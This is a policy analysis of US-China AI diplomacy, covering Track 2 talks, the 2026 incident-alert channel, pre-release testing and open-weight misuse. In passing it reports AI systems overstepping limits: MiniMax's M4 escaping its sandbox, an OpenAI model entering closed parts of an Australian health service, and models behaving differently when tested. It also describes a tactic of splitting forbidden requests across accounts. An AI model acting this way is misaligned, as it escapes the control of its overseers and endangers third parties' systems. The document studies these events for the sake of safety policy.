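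Both sides started with military language. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and the American glossary both open with weapons, and the American one takes many of its definitions from the US Department of Defense. Military language makes sense in a dialogue on national security, but it makes the glossaries less useful to a company that wants to report a problem with a chatbot or a coding agent.

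The American definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only events that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For China, 20 percent is about 280 million people, so an epidemic started with a model's help could kill ten million there without meeting the first condition. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs a warning sign that appears long before harm reaches that threshold.

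The American experts define "loss of control" as a situation in which people can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. An engineer would want to know whether this includes an agent that escapes its test environment for ten minutes before someone switches it off. Two companies would need to agree on the answer before comparing how often they have lost control of a model.

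No public evidence shows that Chinese companies helped write these glossaries. The 2024 standard on generative AI is a closer example of vocabulary that company staff helped develop. It includes five tests for "excessive agency", which it links to unintended consequences. Such tests make a term much clearer because two laboratories can run them on the same model and compare the results.

### Contacts for a crisis

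People who have met before may find it easier to reach each other when something goes wrong. Meserole said that relationships formed at the first in-person meetings helped the Brookings and Tsinghua teams keep working when COVID-19 forced them online. Without such trust, an official hotline can fail. Kimmel recounts that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

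There is no documented case in which a contact made through Track 2 helped a Chinese AI company and a foreign one handle an incident. Xiao cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails, because a Z.AI model helped the company respond. But Hugging Face had downloaded the model and didn't need to call anyone at Z.AI, so the case provides little evidence about the value of personal contacts.

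Contacts would matter more if the failing system were a closed model or the victim needed information only the developer had. Xiao suggests the two governments name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers know most about frontier risks but only governments can manage a national crisis. A company engineer who knows a foreign counterpart could help clarify what a model is doing, but would still need permission to share internal records.

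### What confidentiality hides

The information most useful to other developers is also the most awkward for a company to share. An employee who describes a near miss might alarm customers, alert a competitor or invite questions from the regulator. Employees of Z.AI or MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong, would also have to think about investors. Xiao argues that experts need places to disagree and compare methods without exposing themselves or their companies to political, regulatory or reputational trouble.

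The same privacy prevents outsiders from judging whether company experts make a difference. The National Committee published the delegates' names but not who proposed which recommendation, and other organizers publish less. A Chinese engineer may have used a meeting to explain a serious failure that the press never reported, or the participants may have said only what was already public.

The published lists therefore probably understate what companies contribute, especially since some experts help only with preparation, but this doesn't justify optimistic guesses about what is missing. Organizers could make the record more useful without identifying speakers. For example, they could publish how many participants work for model developers and whether any of them presented test results that were not yet public.

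### Is Track 2 only talk?

Track 2 participants cannot require governments or companies to act. Xiao, who has defended these talks for years, acknowledged in January 2025 that tensions between the two countries had limited the talks' progress and that new sanctions made meetings harder. The October 2025 delegates recommended including AI companies, but that will happen only if the next organizers invite them and the companies accept.

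Participants may also be too hopeful. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety, to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about almost every subject. Thirteen people, found through personal contacts and referrals, are too few to settle the matter, but the former officials had seen more negotiations fail.

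China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously limit what individual companies and scientists can do. Chinese company experts who avoid criticizing their country's rules at home have even more reason to avoid it in front of Americans, so the Americans may hear about a company's experience only where it agrees with state policy.

Defenders reply that Track 2 has a different purpose from negotiation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes it as a way to explore ideas that governments can't or won't discuss in public. Xiao similarly argues that scholars can prepare a subject before officials are ready for it. She was encouraged that the five main nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

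Experts sometimes agree on a principle before their leaders do. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams concluded that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in November 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discussed their seven years in the talks and emphasized the value of continuing a dialogue despite competition. They have a personal stake in that view, but a steady group of participants can at least return to a disagreement instead of starting again each time.

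Meserole gave a more specific reason why talks can help even without a signed agreement. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand how military AI can fail, they may expect China to deploy it without proper safeguards, and feel pressure to cut corners themselves to keep up. A memo from the Chinese side that accurately describes those failures would give the Americans one less reason to rush. The same reasoning applies to Chinese planners' beliefs about the United States.

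One weakness of the argument is that a person can understand a danger and still take the risk. Company experts could help address this. A scholar can show that people in China know about a type of failure, but an engineer can say whether a developer tests for it and what happened the last time a model failed. If the model's weights are public, foreign researchers can check part of that account. This makes a constrained expert more useful than critics might expect, as long as the conversation stays on claims that both sides can test.

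## How company input reaches official talks

Accounts of the official US-China talks on AI mention presidents, diplomats and trade officials, but nobody from a Chinese AI company. Officials may have consulted companies beforehand without saying so. Even if they did, what an engineer at Z.AI or DeepSeek knows would have to pass through several people to reach the negotiators, and technical detail is easily lost on the way.

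### Geneva and Lima

The American and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI on May 14, 2024, in Geneva. Asia Society's briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that two officials led the American delegation: the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side through its department for relations with North America and Oceania, not its arms control department.

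The science ministry, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) and the industry ministry also took part for China, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The CAC and the industry ministry deal with AI developers regularly, so they could have passed on what companies had told them.

The meeting produced no joint statement and no projects. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American chip restrictions. In Geopolitechs's view, the Chinese saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialist channel on risk. A professional model tester would have been more useful in a specialist meeting on risk than in one about the whole relationship.

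In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing this agreement. That may give the meeting too much credit, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the same principle in their unofficial talks. AI companies had little to add to either set of talks, because the principle concerns how armed forces organize their command.

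The Geneva channel lapsed after President Trump returned to office. Asia Society blames its staffing. Generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it, without backing from any institution that had both technical skill and authority over frontier models. Staffing is probably only part of the explanation, because Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and more interested in chip controls. It might well have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

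### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, but the White House made no matching announcement. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more positive on CNBC, saying the talks would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

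AI Safety in China reported that Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to start. On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations. The readout from the state news agency Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has a single sentence on AI, at the end. Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry called the New York discussion the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism and promised to keep in close touch with Washington through it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

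Sheehan's guide to the Chinese agencies had suggested that the planning commission or the foreign ministry might lead the delegation, but the dialogue began under He, a vice-premier who oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States. Asia Society says He's network of officials still has influence inside the planning commission. A company that wanted to tell He about its experience would therefore probably do best to go through the commission or the commerce ministry, neither of which is mainly a technical agency.

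The foreign ministry doesn't appear to run the dialogue. On October 8 a reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao told the reporter to ask the "competent authorities", according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

### What the governments agreed in September

After the New York meeting, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Beijing accepted within a week, and the two governments announced the agreement in separate statements on September 25 and 26, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington.

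The U.S. and Chinese statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both establish a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the Chinese had agreed to the term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. Since the White House uses its term for AI in general, the difference probably doesn't change what the dialogue covers.

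The dates differ slightly too. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" according to Washington and "in November 2026" according to Beijing.

The two presidents had apparently agreed on the incident channel in principle and left its design for later. Berkowitz points out that neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each would have to tell the other. A week after the agreement, Brown still described the system as something Washington was going to propose (*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). At the same summit, the presidents also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), so the AI channel was part of a wider effort to keep accidents from escalating.

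The best evidence of what Beijing wanted next comes from a Chinese state-media account on social media, in Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told it that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific questions in November. The account lists three likely subjects:

- **Shared categories of risk.** The two sides would decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control.
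- **Rules for reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government fails to report.
- **A wider setting.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

Yuyuan Tantian cites a model escaping or getting out of control as an example of a reportable incident. MiniMax's M4 did roughly that when it broke out of its sandbox, so engineers who have dealt with such a case could help with the first two subjects. The account consulted a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and central participants in Track 2 talks, among others, but it doesn't mention anyone from a Chinese developer.

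### Whether the November exchange took place

On November 10, Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Of the subjects mentioned so far, this one depends most on companies, because they run many of those tests themselves.

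The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for cooperation in technology, trade and cultural exchange, but it attributes the specific plans for AI only to Bessent.

Trump and Xi met on November 19 for about an hour, which also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), again has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

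Bessent was more definite the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the same interview he spoke only of major military operations, which would leave AI free to make many smaller decisions. Xinhua doesn't mention the military in connection with AI. If both governments confirmed the agreement, it would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But a week later neither had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

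It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as that exchange, which would fit Bessent's speech. Officials could also have met separately without announcing it, or postponed the session. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, appeared on November 24 with a caption that still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent, as quoted by AsiaOne, reported progress on testing methods or the incident channel. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

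### From a company to the negotiators

| Meeting | Who spoke for the governments | Company people |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; Chinese foreign ministry, with four other agencies | None among the agencies listed; any earlier consultation is unknown |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | No known role |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | None named in the AI discussion; Bessent said leading American developers were working with their government |
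| New York, September 2026 | Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng | None named; any earlier consultation is unknown |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | None named in the AI discussion; any earlier consultation is unknown |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | None named in the AI discussion; business leaders had their own summit in the city |
| Separate exchange, November 2026 | Unknown, if it happened | Unknown |

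Chinese companies usually send their input through the CAC or the industry ministry. Both agencies sent people to Geneva, but it is unclear whether either has a part in the new dialogue. Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly, so a developer's report of a dangerous failure could go through the CAC to Xi and then down to He Lifeng's team. It would probably arrive as a short warning, without the test details another engineer would want.

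Think tanks offer a second route. Asia Society writes that the foreign ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, with Fu Ying as honorary dean. Alibaba wrote its discussion draft on AI governance with the same institute, so the company's views could reach the ministry through a single intermediary. This route helps less when trade officials run the talks, unless the institute also briefs them.

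American think tanks can also pass on Chinese companies' views. Graylin and Triolo, who heard from the heads of Chinese laboratories at the 2026 Shanghai conference, are both fellows at the Asia Society's China center, whose briefing on the dialogue draws on their work. China Daily reported that Brookings also held a discussion in early October of practical steps for the official talks. An American official who followed this work could learn what Chinese developers say about chips and regulation, but only secondhand.

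Less information would be lost if the same person attended both unofficial and official meetings. The National Committee is the most obvious place to look for such people, since it runs the Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy and hosted Bessent and Xie in November. Its 2025 delegates wanted AI companies in future dialogues, but it is not known whether any of them told Bessent this.

On the Chinese side, Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi, the Beijing safety researcher who helped grade companies for the AI Safety Index. He would be a promising choice because he has compared several developers and works for none of them. Others could come from the network of experts around CnAISDA. But US officials, including those at CAISI, the government's testing center, have so far had little serious contact with any of them. The two sides' technical experts might therefore have to get to know each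 other during the official talks, although unofficial meetings are supposed to let them do so beforehand.

A Chinese company could also talk to the American government directly, but this became much harder in 2026. On September 8, twelve days before the New York meeting, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Lawyers at these companies would now likely advise engineers not to discuss their training methods with American officials.

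Washington can still test open-weight models without the companies' help, but the results don't show what a developer tried before release, or why.

Other governments have had better access to Chinese AI companies. Z.AI and MiniMax both signed the safety commitments that Britain and South Korea arranged in 2024 and 2025. California is another possibility. Jerry McNerney, a state senator there, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation while the federal government moved more slowly. California could perhaps help companies compare tests, but it couldn't represent the United States in a crisis.

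### The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke at the Security Council meeting on September 23, 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that countries start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then work out how to verify each other's promises, and finally build a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

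Roytburg names no Chinese company among the speakers, though her article doesn't list everyone who spoke. Z.AI was present only in that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face described his company's use of Z.AI's model. As a user, he couldn't say what Z.AI had found when testing the model.

The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio co-chaired. Such a panel could collect evidence from developers in both countries and publish it without revealing every source. It is unknown whether any Chinese developer has given the panel evidence.

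China prefers to work through the UN or bodies it leads. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Society reports that the organization will be based in Shanghai. Chinese companies would find the setting familiar and would be among governments that might buy their services or adopt their models, but Roytburg mentions no formal role for them. The United States isn't a member, so American officials would hear about the discussions only second-hand.

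Washington also does not want such bodies to write the rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He opposed global rules again in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Evidence that a Chinese company gave to the UN would probably influence the Chinese position more than the American one. It could still enter the bilateral talks if Beijing got wider participation onto the agenda.

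### Where the idea of the incident channel came from

Two Chinese scholars called for communication about AI incidents in the same week that Trump visited Beijing. On May 12, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS listed it among narrow subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. On May 14, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed mechanisms for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. AI Safety in China summarized both articles. Four months later the governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but the timing alone does not show that the scholars gave them the idea.

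The strongest reason to doubt that the proposal came from the scholars is that the United States made it. Their idea would have had to reach Bessent's team, and there is no public evidence that it did. The scholars could more easily have influenced Beijing's answer.

American officials could have got the idea from many other sources. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and the two countries' armed forces were already working on crisis communication. The July attack on Hugging Face showed how quickly AI agents could cause trouble at a company unconnected to their developer. American participants in Track 2 talks may have made the same suggestion as their Chinese colleagues, and so may American AI companies. Amodei and Altman didn't speak at the UN until three days after Bessent announced the proposal, but they could have raised the subject privately much earlier.

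Officials could also have influenced the experts. Chinese experts who write during a presidential visit may know what officials are considering and want to prepare readers for it. AI Safety in China notes that their views are not official policy, but that doesn't establish who spoke to whom beforehand.

A dated memo would be much better evidence, especially if it reached the negotiators before September 20 and an official later confirmed using it. Matching wording would help only if the wording were unusual. The phrase "a communication channel for incidents" is so ordinary that several people could have thought of it independently.

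Xiao's article also contains the more specific argument that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. In November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two ideas are similar, but Bessent's phrase is vague enough to cover almost any dispute.

Beijing's quick acceptance suggests that Chinese officials had thought about the question before September. The scholars may have contributed to that thinking, but the evidence supports no stronger claim. The evidence of company influence is even weaker, because neither Xiao nor Cai works for a company and nothing shows that a developer gave them examples. If the channel's detailed rules included a particular reporting deadline or a technical definition of an escaped model, researchers could better test for influence by looking for the same details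 in earlier proposals by scholars and companies.

### What American companies can tell their own government

American developers have more regular ways than Chinese developers to tell their government about severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society reports that Anthropic and the agency then developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions and shared the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

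An executive order of June 2026 extended this cooperation by encouraging developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, so that security agencies can run classified tests of the models' hacking ability. Participation is voluntary. In May, Bessent had called Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "very good partners" of the government in the CNBC interview that Geopolitechs quotes.

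Chinese companies also have close contact with their government, but the tests it requires deal mostly with forbidden content. Asia Society finds that CnAISDA seems to have good relations with the leading laboratories, but finds no Chinese equivalent of the way CAISI's evaluators work with American developers. An American negotiator who needed to know whether a new model could help build a weapon could ask an agency that had run such tests, while a Chinese negotiator might first have to find out which ministry to ask.

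The American advantage is less secure than it looks. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. The Commerce Department also used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so even a company that cooperates closely with the government can come into conflict with it.

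The companies' knowledge may not reach the American delegation either. Bessent's Treasury has few staff working on AI and would have to coordinate many better-informed agencies. CAISI has the most technical knowledge, but Asia Society considers it an awkward diplomatic partner because it publishes assessments of Chinese models that Beijing may regard as political.

A company's access to its government doesn't guarantee influence over the government's position. Roytburg reports that the day after Amodei asked the Security Council for shared rules, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement, a criticism that applies to both countries. Asia Society argues that any agreement will need a way for the laboratories, the Frontier Model Forum, CAISI and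 CnAISDA to give input, but the September statements don't create one.

The lack of such a mechanism will matter more if the talks turn to pre-release testing, as Bessent expected. Abiri also wants the talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. American officials could prepare with results from their own agencies' tests of unreleased models. Chinese officials would have a greater need for company volunteers, who could explain tests such as those Z.AI ran before publishing GLM-5.3.

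## What company experience could add to the talks, and what limits it

Company engineers could help negotiators most with incident alerts, testing before release, and the misuse of open-weight models by criminals and terrorists, all likely subjects for the US-China AI Dialogue. Negotiators need some facts on each subject that only developers have, but they rarely need the code, training data or customer records that a company would most want to protect.

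### Incident alerts

By November 17, neither government had said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). To choose a threshold, negotiators have to know how often things go wrong. A threshold that is too low will produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them carefully, while one that is too high will prevent warnings in the first hours, when they would be most useful.

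Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* defines an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would exclude a model that slowly gets worse.

A recent case shows a gap in this definition, because a threshold based only on harm would miss the events most likely to cause a misunderstanding. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that patient records had been accessed, and the event probably didn't call for a large-scale response. But if a Chinese model did the same to an American government service, Washington could easily take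 it for espionage.

Only developers know how many such events happen and how long it takes to understand one. A company could report, for example, that its agents had left their test environments six times in a year, that engineers usually noticed within an hour, and that finding the cause took about a week. Those figures would help officials set a threshold and a deadline without revealing how the model works. A company that didn't want to publish its figures could give them to CAICT, which could combine them with those of other developers. The Frontier Model Forum could do the same for American companies.

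The alert could be a short form stating when the incident began, what kind of system is involved, whether the system is still running, whether it has reached anyone else's computers and what has slowed it down. Elmgren and Koh suggest borrowing from existing templates, such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. They also want the two governments to use the channel regularly for non-emergency exchanges, so that staff know how it works before a crisis. Near misses that companies have already fixed would be good material for these exchanges.

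### Testing before release

Negotiators need to know how the hacking test behind a score was set up, but they don't need to be able to run one. They should also know how long a serious test takes, because a government that demands results within three days will get superficial ones.

Developers know which tests have changed a decision and which tests every model passes. Singer of the Carnegie Endowment suggests in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States and China discuss how to organize red teams. He would exclude the methods they use to get a model to reveal sensitive data, and the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology.

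American and Chinese evaluators would learn more from testing a model that both countries already have than from a discussion. Each team could measure the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, and then compare its scores and set-up with the other's. If one team got 40 percent and the other 55, they would have to find out why, and neither would have disclosed anything about an unreleased model. There is some reason to expect comparable results, since Singer writes that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found Shanghai AI Lab's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's.

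At the Brookings discussion that China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan named two harder problems: models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and sandboxes that fail to contain the model. MiniMax could help with the second, since its M4 model escaped from a sandbox. The company could describe what kind of barrier failed and what it changed afterwards, without publishing the steps the model took.

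### Open-weight models in the hands of criminals and terrorists

The two countries' interests overlap most on preventing non-state actors from misusing AI. Bessent has described the planned protocol as a way to keep powerful models from such groups, and Tsinghua CISS calls preventing this misuse the most promising area for early cooperation. It also ranked among the top subjects in Kimmel's small survey when he combined the ratings for value and feasibility.

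Bessent's aim is impossible for models whose weights are already public, and negotiators need to understand this before drafting anything. They can still discuss which abilities developers should hold back in future, and how to find and remove dangerous altered copies.

Developers know what people have attempted on their hosted services and, if they have tested this, what happens when their own model's safeguards are removed. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes sharing some information about the attempts on hosted services, including examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behavior, suspected aims and the types of groups involved. Prompts are the riskiest to share, because others could use one that works to misuse a model. A company could instead describe the pattern, for example that users split a forbidden request into harmless-looking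 parts across several accounts, and state how often its filter caught this. Developers in both countries could then look for the same pattern.

Chan also wants common, non-binding guidelines to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals choose the least restrictive model available in either country. Such guidelines would work better for hosted services than for open-weight models, since criminals can keep using an older version they have already downloaded.

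A Chinese developer is more likely to discuss weak safeguards if it doesn't expect the Americans to respond by demanding a ban. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) consider the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from joint work. They advise Washington not to use the talks to push China away from open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies.

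### An attack on a bank

Suppose criminals use an altered copy of Plover, a fictional Chinese open-weight model, to attack a bank in Singapore that has a branch in New York. The bank's investigators recover the copy. The times below are rough guesses, since nobody has publicly tried the incident channel.

| Step | What people there know | What they don't pass on | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | What happened on its systems; what the recovered copy looks like | Customer records; details of its defenses | 2–5 days |
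| Model-sharing site | Which account uploaded the copy, when, and how often people downloaded it | The account holder's details, without a legal order | 1–2 days |
| Developer | How the copy differs from the original and what it can do | Most test results; internal warnings before release | 3–7 days |
| Chinese ministry | The developer's summary; reports from other agencies | Most of the technical detail; anything politically awkward | 2–7 days |
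| Incident channel | Whether the case meets the agreed threshold | Anything outside the agreed form | Up to 2 days |
| Washington | Beijing's message; reports from American regulators | Intelligence about the attackers | Up to 1 day to warn other banks |

The bank would have trouble identifying the model. A file's digital fingerprint is a short code computed from its contents, so changing a single weight changes the code. The bank could send the fingerprint to model-sharing sites, but they would find a match only if the criminals had downloaded the altered copy instead of making it themselves. A site with a match could remove its copy, but not copies already downloaded. Without a match, someone would have to compare the weights with those of known models. This would often work, since light retraining leaves most weights nearly unchanged.

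Plover's developer could then work out what the retraining had added. It would finish sooner if it had tried the same kind of tampering before release, because it would already know roughly what to expect. But it would have no record of who ran the copy, and its lawyers might want it to say as little as possible.

ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes draft laws by Chinese legal scholars that could worry the lawyers. One draft would make a model's provider fully liable, alongside others, if it knew or should have known about the misuse, with exemptions for open-source models. Another would shift the burden of proof to the provider. Neither is law, but a company that expected such a law would hesitate to write down that its own tests had predicted the attack. A rule that kept reports made promptly from being used in lawsuits would reduce this problem.

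The developer would probably report to the CAC or the industry ministry, whose officials might consult the foreign ministry and the security services before contacting Washington. Each office could shorten the account, so the developer's finding that retraining had doubled Plover's success at hacking tasks might reach Washington as "criminals misused open-source software", which is true but doesn't help another bank protect itself.

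An attack on one bank might not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, but the same tool spreading to ten banks probably would. They also want to keep arguments about who was responsible out of the channel. That would make it easier for Beijing to send a message, but Washington would most want to know whether a government was behind the attack. Elmgren and Koh report that the two sides would need 48 hours' notice to set up a call if they used the existing defense hotline instead.

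Together, these steps would bring Beijing's message to Washington between 8 and 23 days after the bank began its investigation. Washington would know about the attack much sooner, because American rules require banks, including the American operations of foreign banks, to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. It could learn that a Chinese model was involved after three to seven days, when the sharing site found a match. Beijing's silence could then last from five days to more than two weeks, and some American officials would take it as a sign of guilt.

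Most of this delay comes from doing the steps one after another. If the sharing site notified the developer and both governments as soon as it found a match, Beijing could send a two-sentence notice before the developer finished its tests. The first message would then arrive after three to nine days. For this to work, the developer would need a contact who answers at night, and Chinese officials would need permission to pass on an unconfirmed report.

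### Four views of what to share

China Daily reports that Chan prefers to start with what he calls "selective sharing". The governments would exchange limited information about incidents, including ones already in the news, without first negotiating what each must disclose, so they could begin almost immediately. But each government could share only the cases that make it look good, and in the Plover case Beijing could decide to send nothing.

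Sheehan (2026) argues for technical exchanges in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel," each country makes its own models safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and the talks help both do it better. He also thinks detailed discussion shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. An official who has memorized a statement about loss of control will struggle with follow-up questions about a failed test. This is a good argument for including the engineer who ran the test in the talks.

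James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the same Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He considered standards, principles and guidelines more realistic. Companies hold much of the missing data. If they supplied it, Lewis's objection about data would weaken, but the two governments would still see the risks differently.

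According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchange on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her concern has some basis, since Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Bessent wants the United States to set the practices and values for AI models and spread them worldwide.

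Reciprocity can be compatible with Sheehan's idea that each country should act regardless of the other, because he mainly objects to bargaining, especially to China offering more safety in return for American chips. He has no objection to both sides bringing something useful, and they wouldn't have to bring the same thing. An American account of how to test for a new ability would be a fair exchange for a Chinese account of which safeguards still worked after a model was published.

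Chan's approach suits the incident channel best because officials can start with public cases and add detail as they gain confidence. Sheehan's approach would make the most use of company engineers. Lewis's standards would be useful later, when the two sides have compared enough tests to know which ones should become standards.

### Commercial interest, state control and trade secrets

A company that publishes its weights benefits if officials believe that altered copies do little harm. Its engineers may believe this too, which makes the bias harder to notice. Negotiators can reduce the problem by asking for measurements that others can repeat, rather than opinions about what rules are necessary. They can also listen to companies with opposite interests, since developers of closed and open-weight models have good reason to look for mistakes in each other's tests.

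Beijing's control over what companies say is harder to get around. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. It also forbids anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organization except the product's maker. If a Chinese model found a flaw in American software, the model's developer could tell the software company but not the American government. American officials have to assume that a flaw they report to a Chinese company will soon reach the Chinese state. Talks that include companies should therefore cover only methods and already fixed flaws.

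One advantage of state approval in official talks is that Beijing can't easily disown a figure that a ministry cleared for an engineer to give, but the Americans still won't know what the ministry removed.

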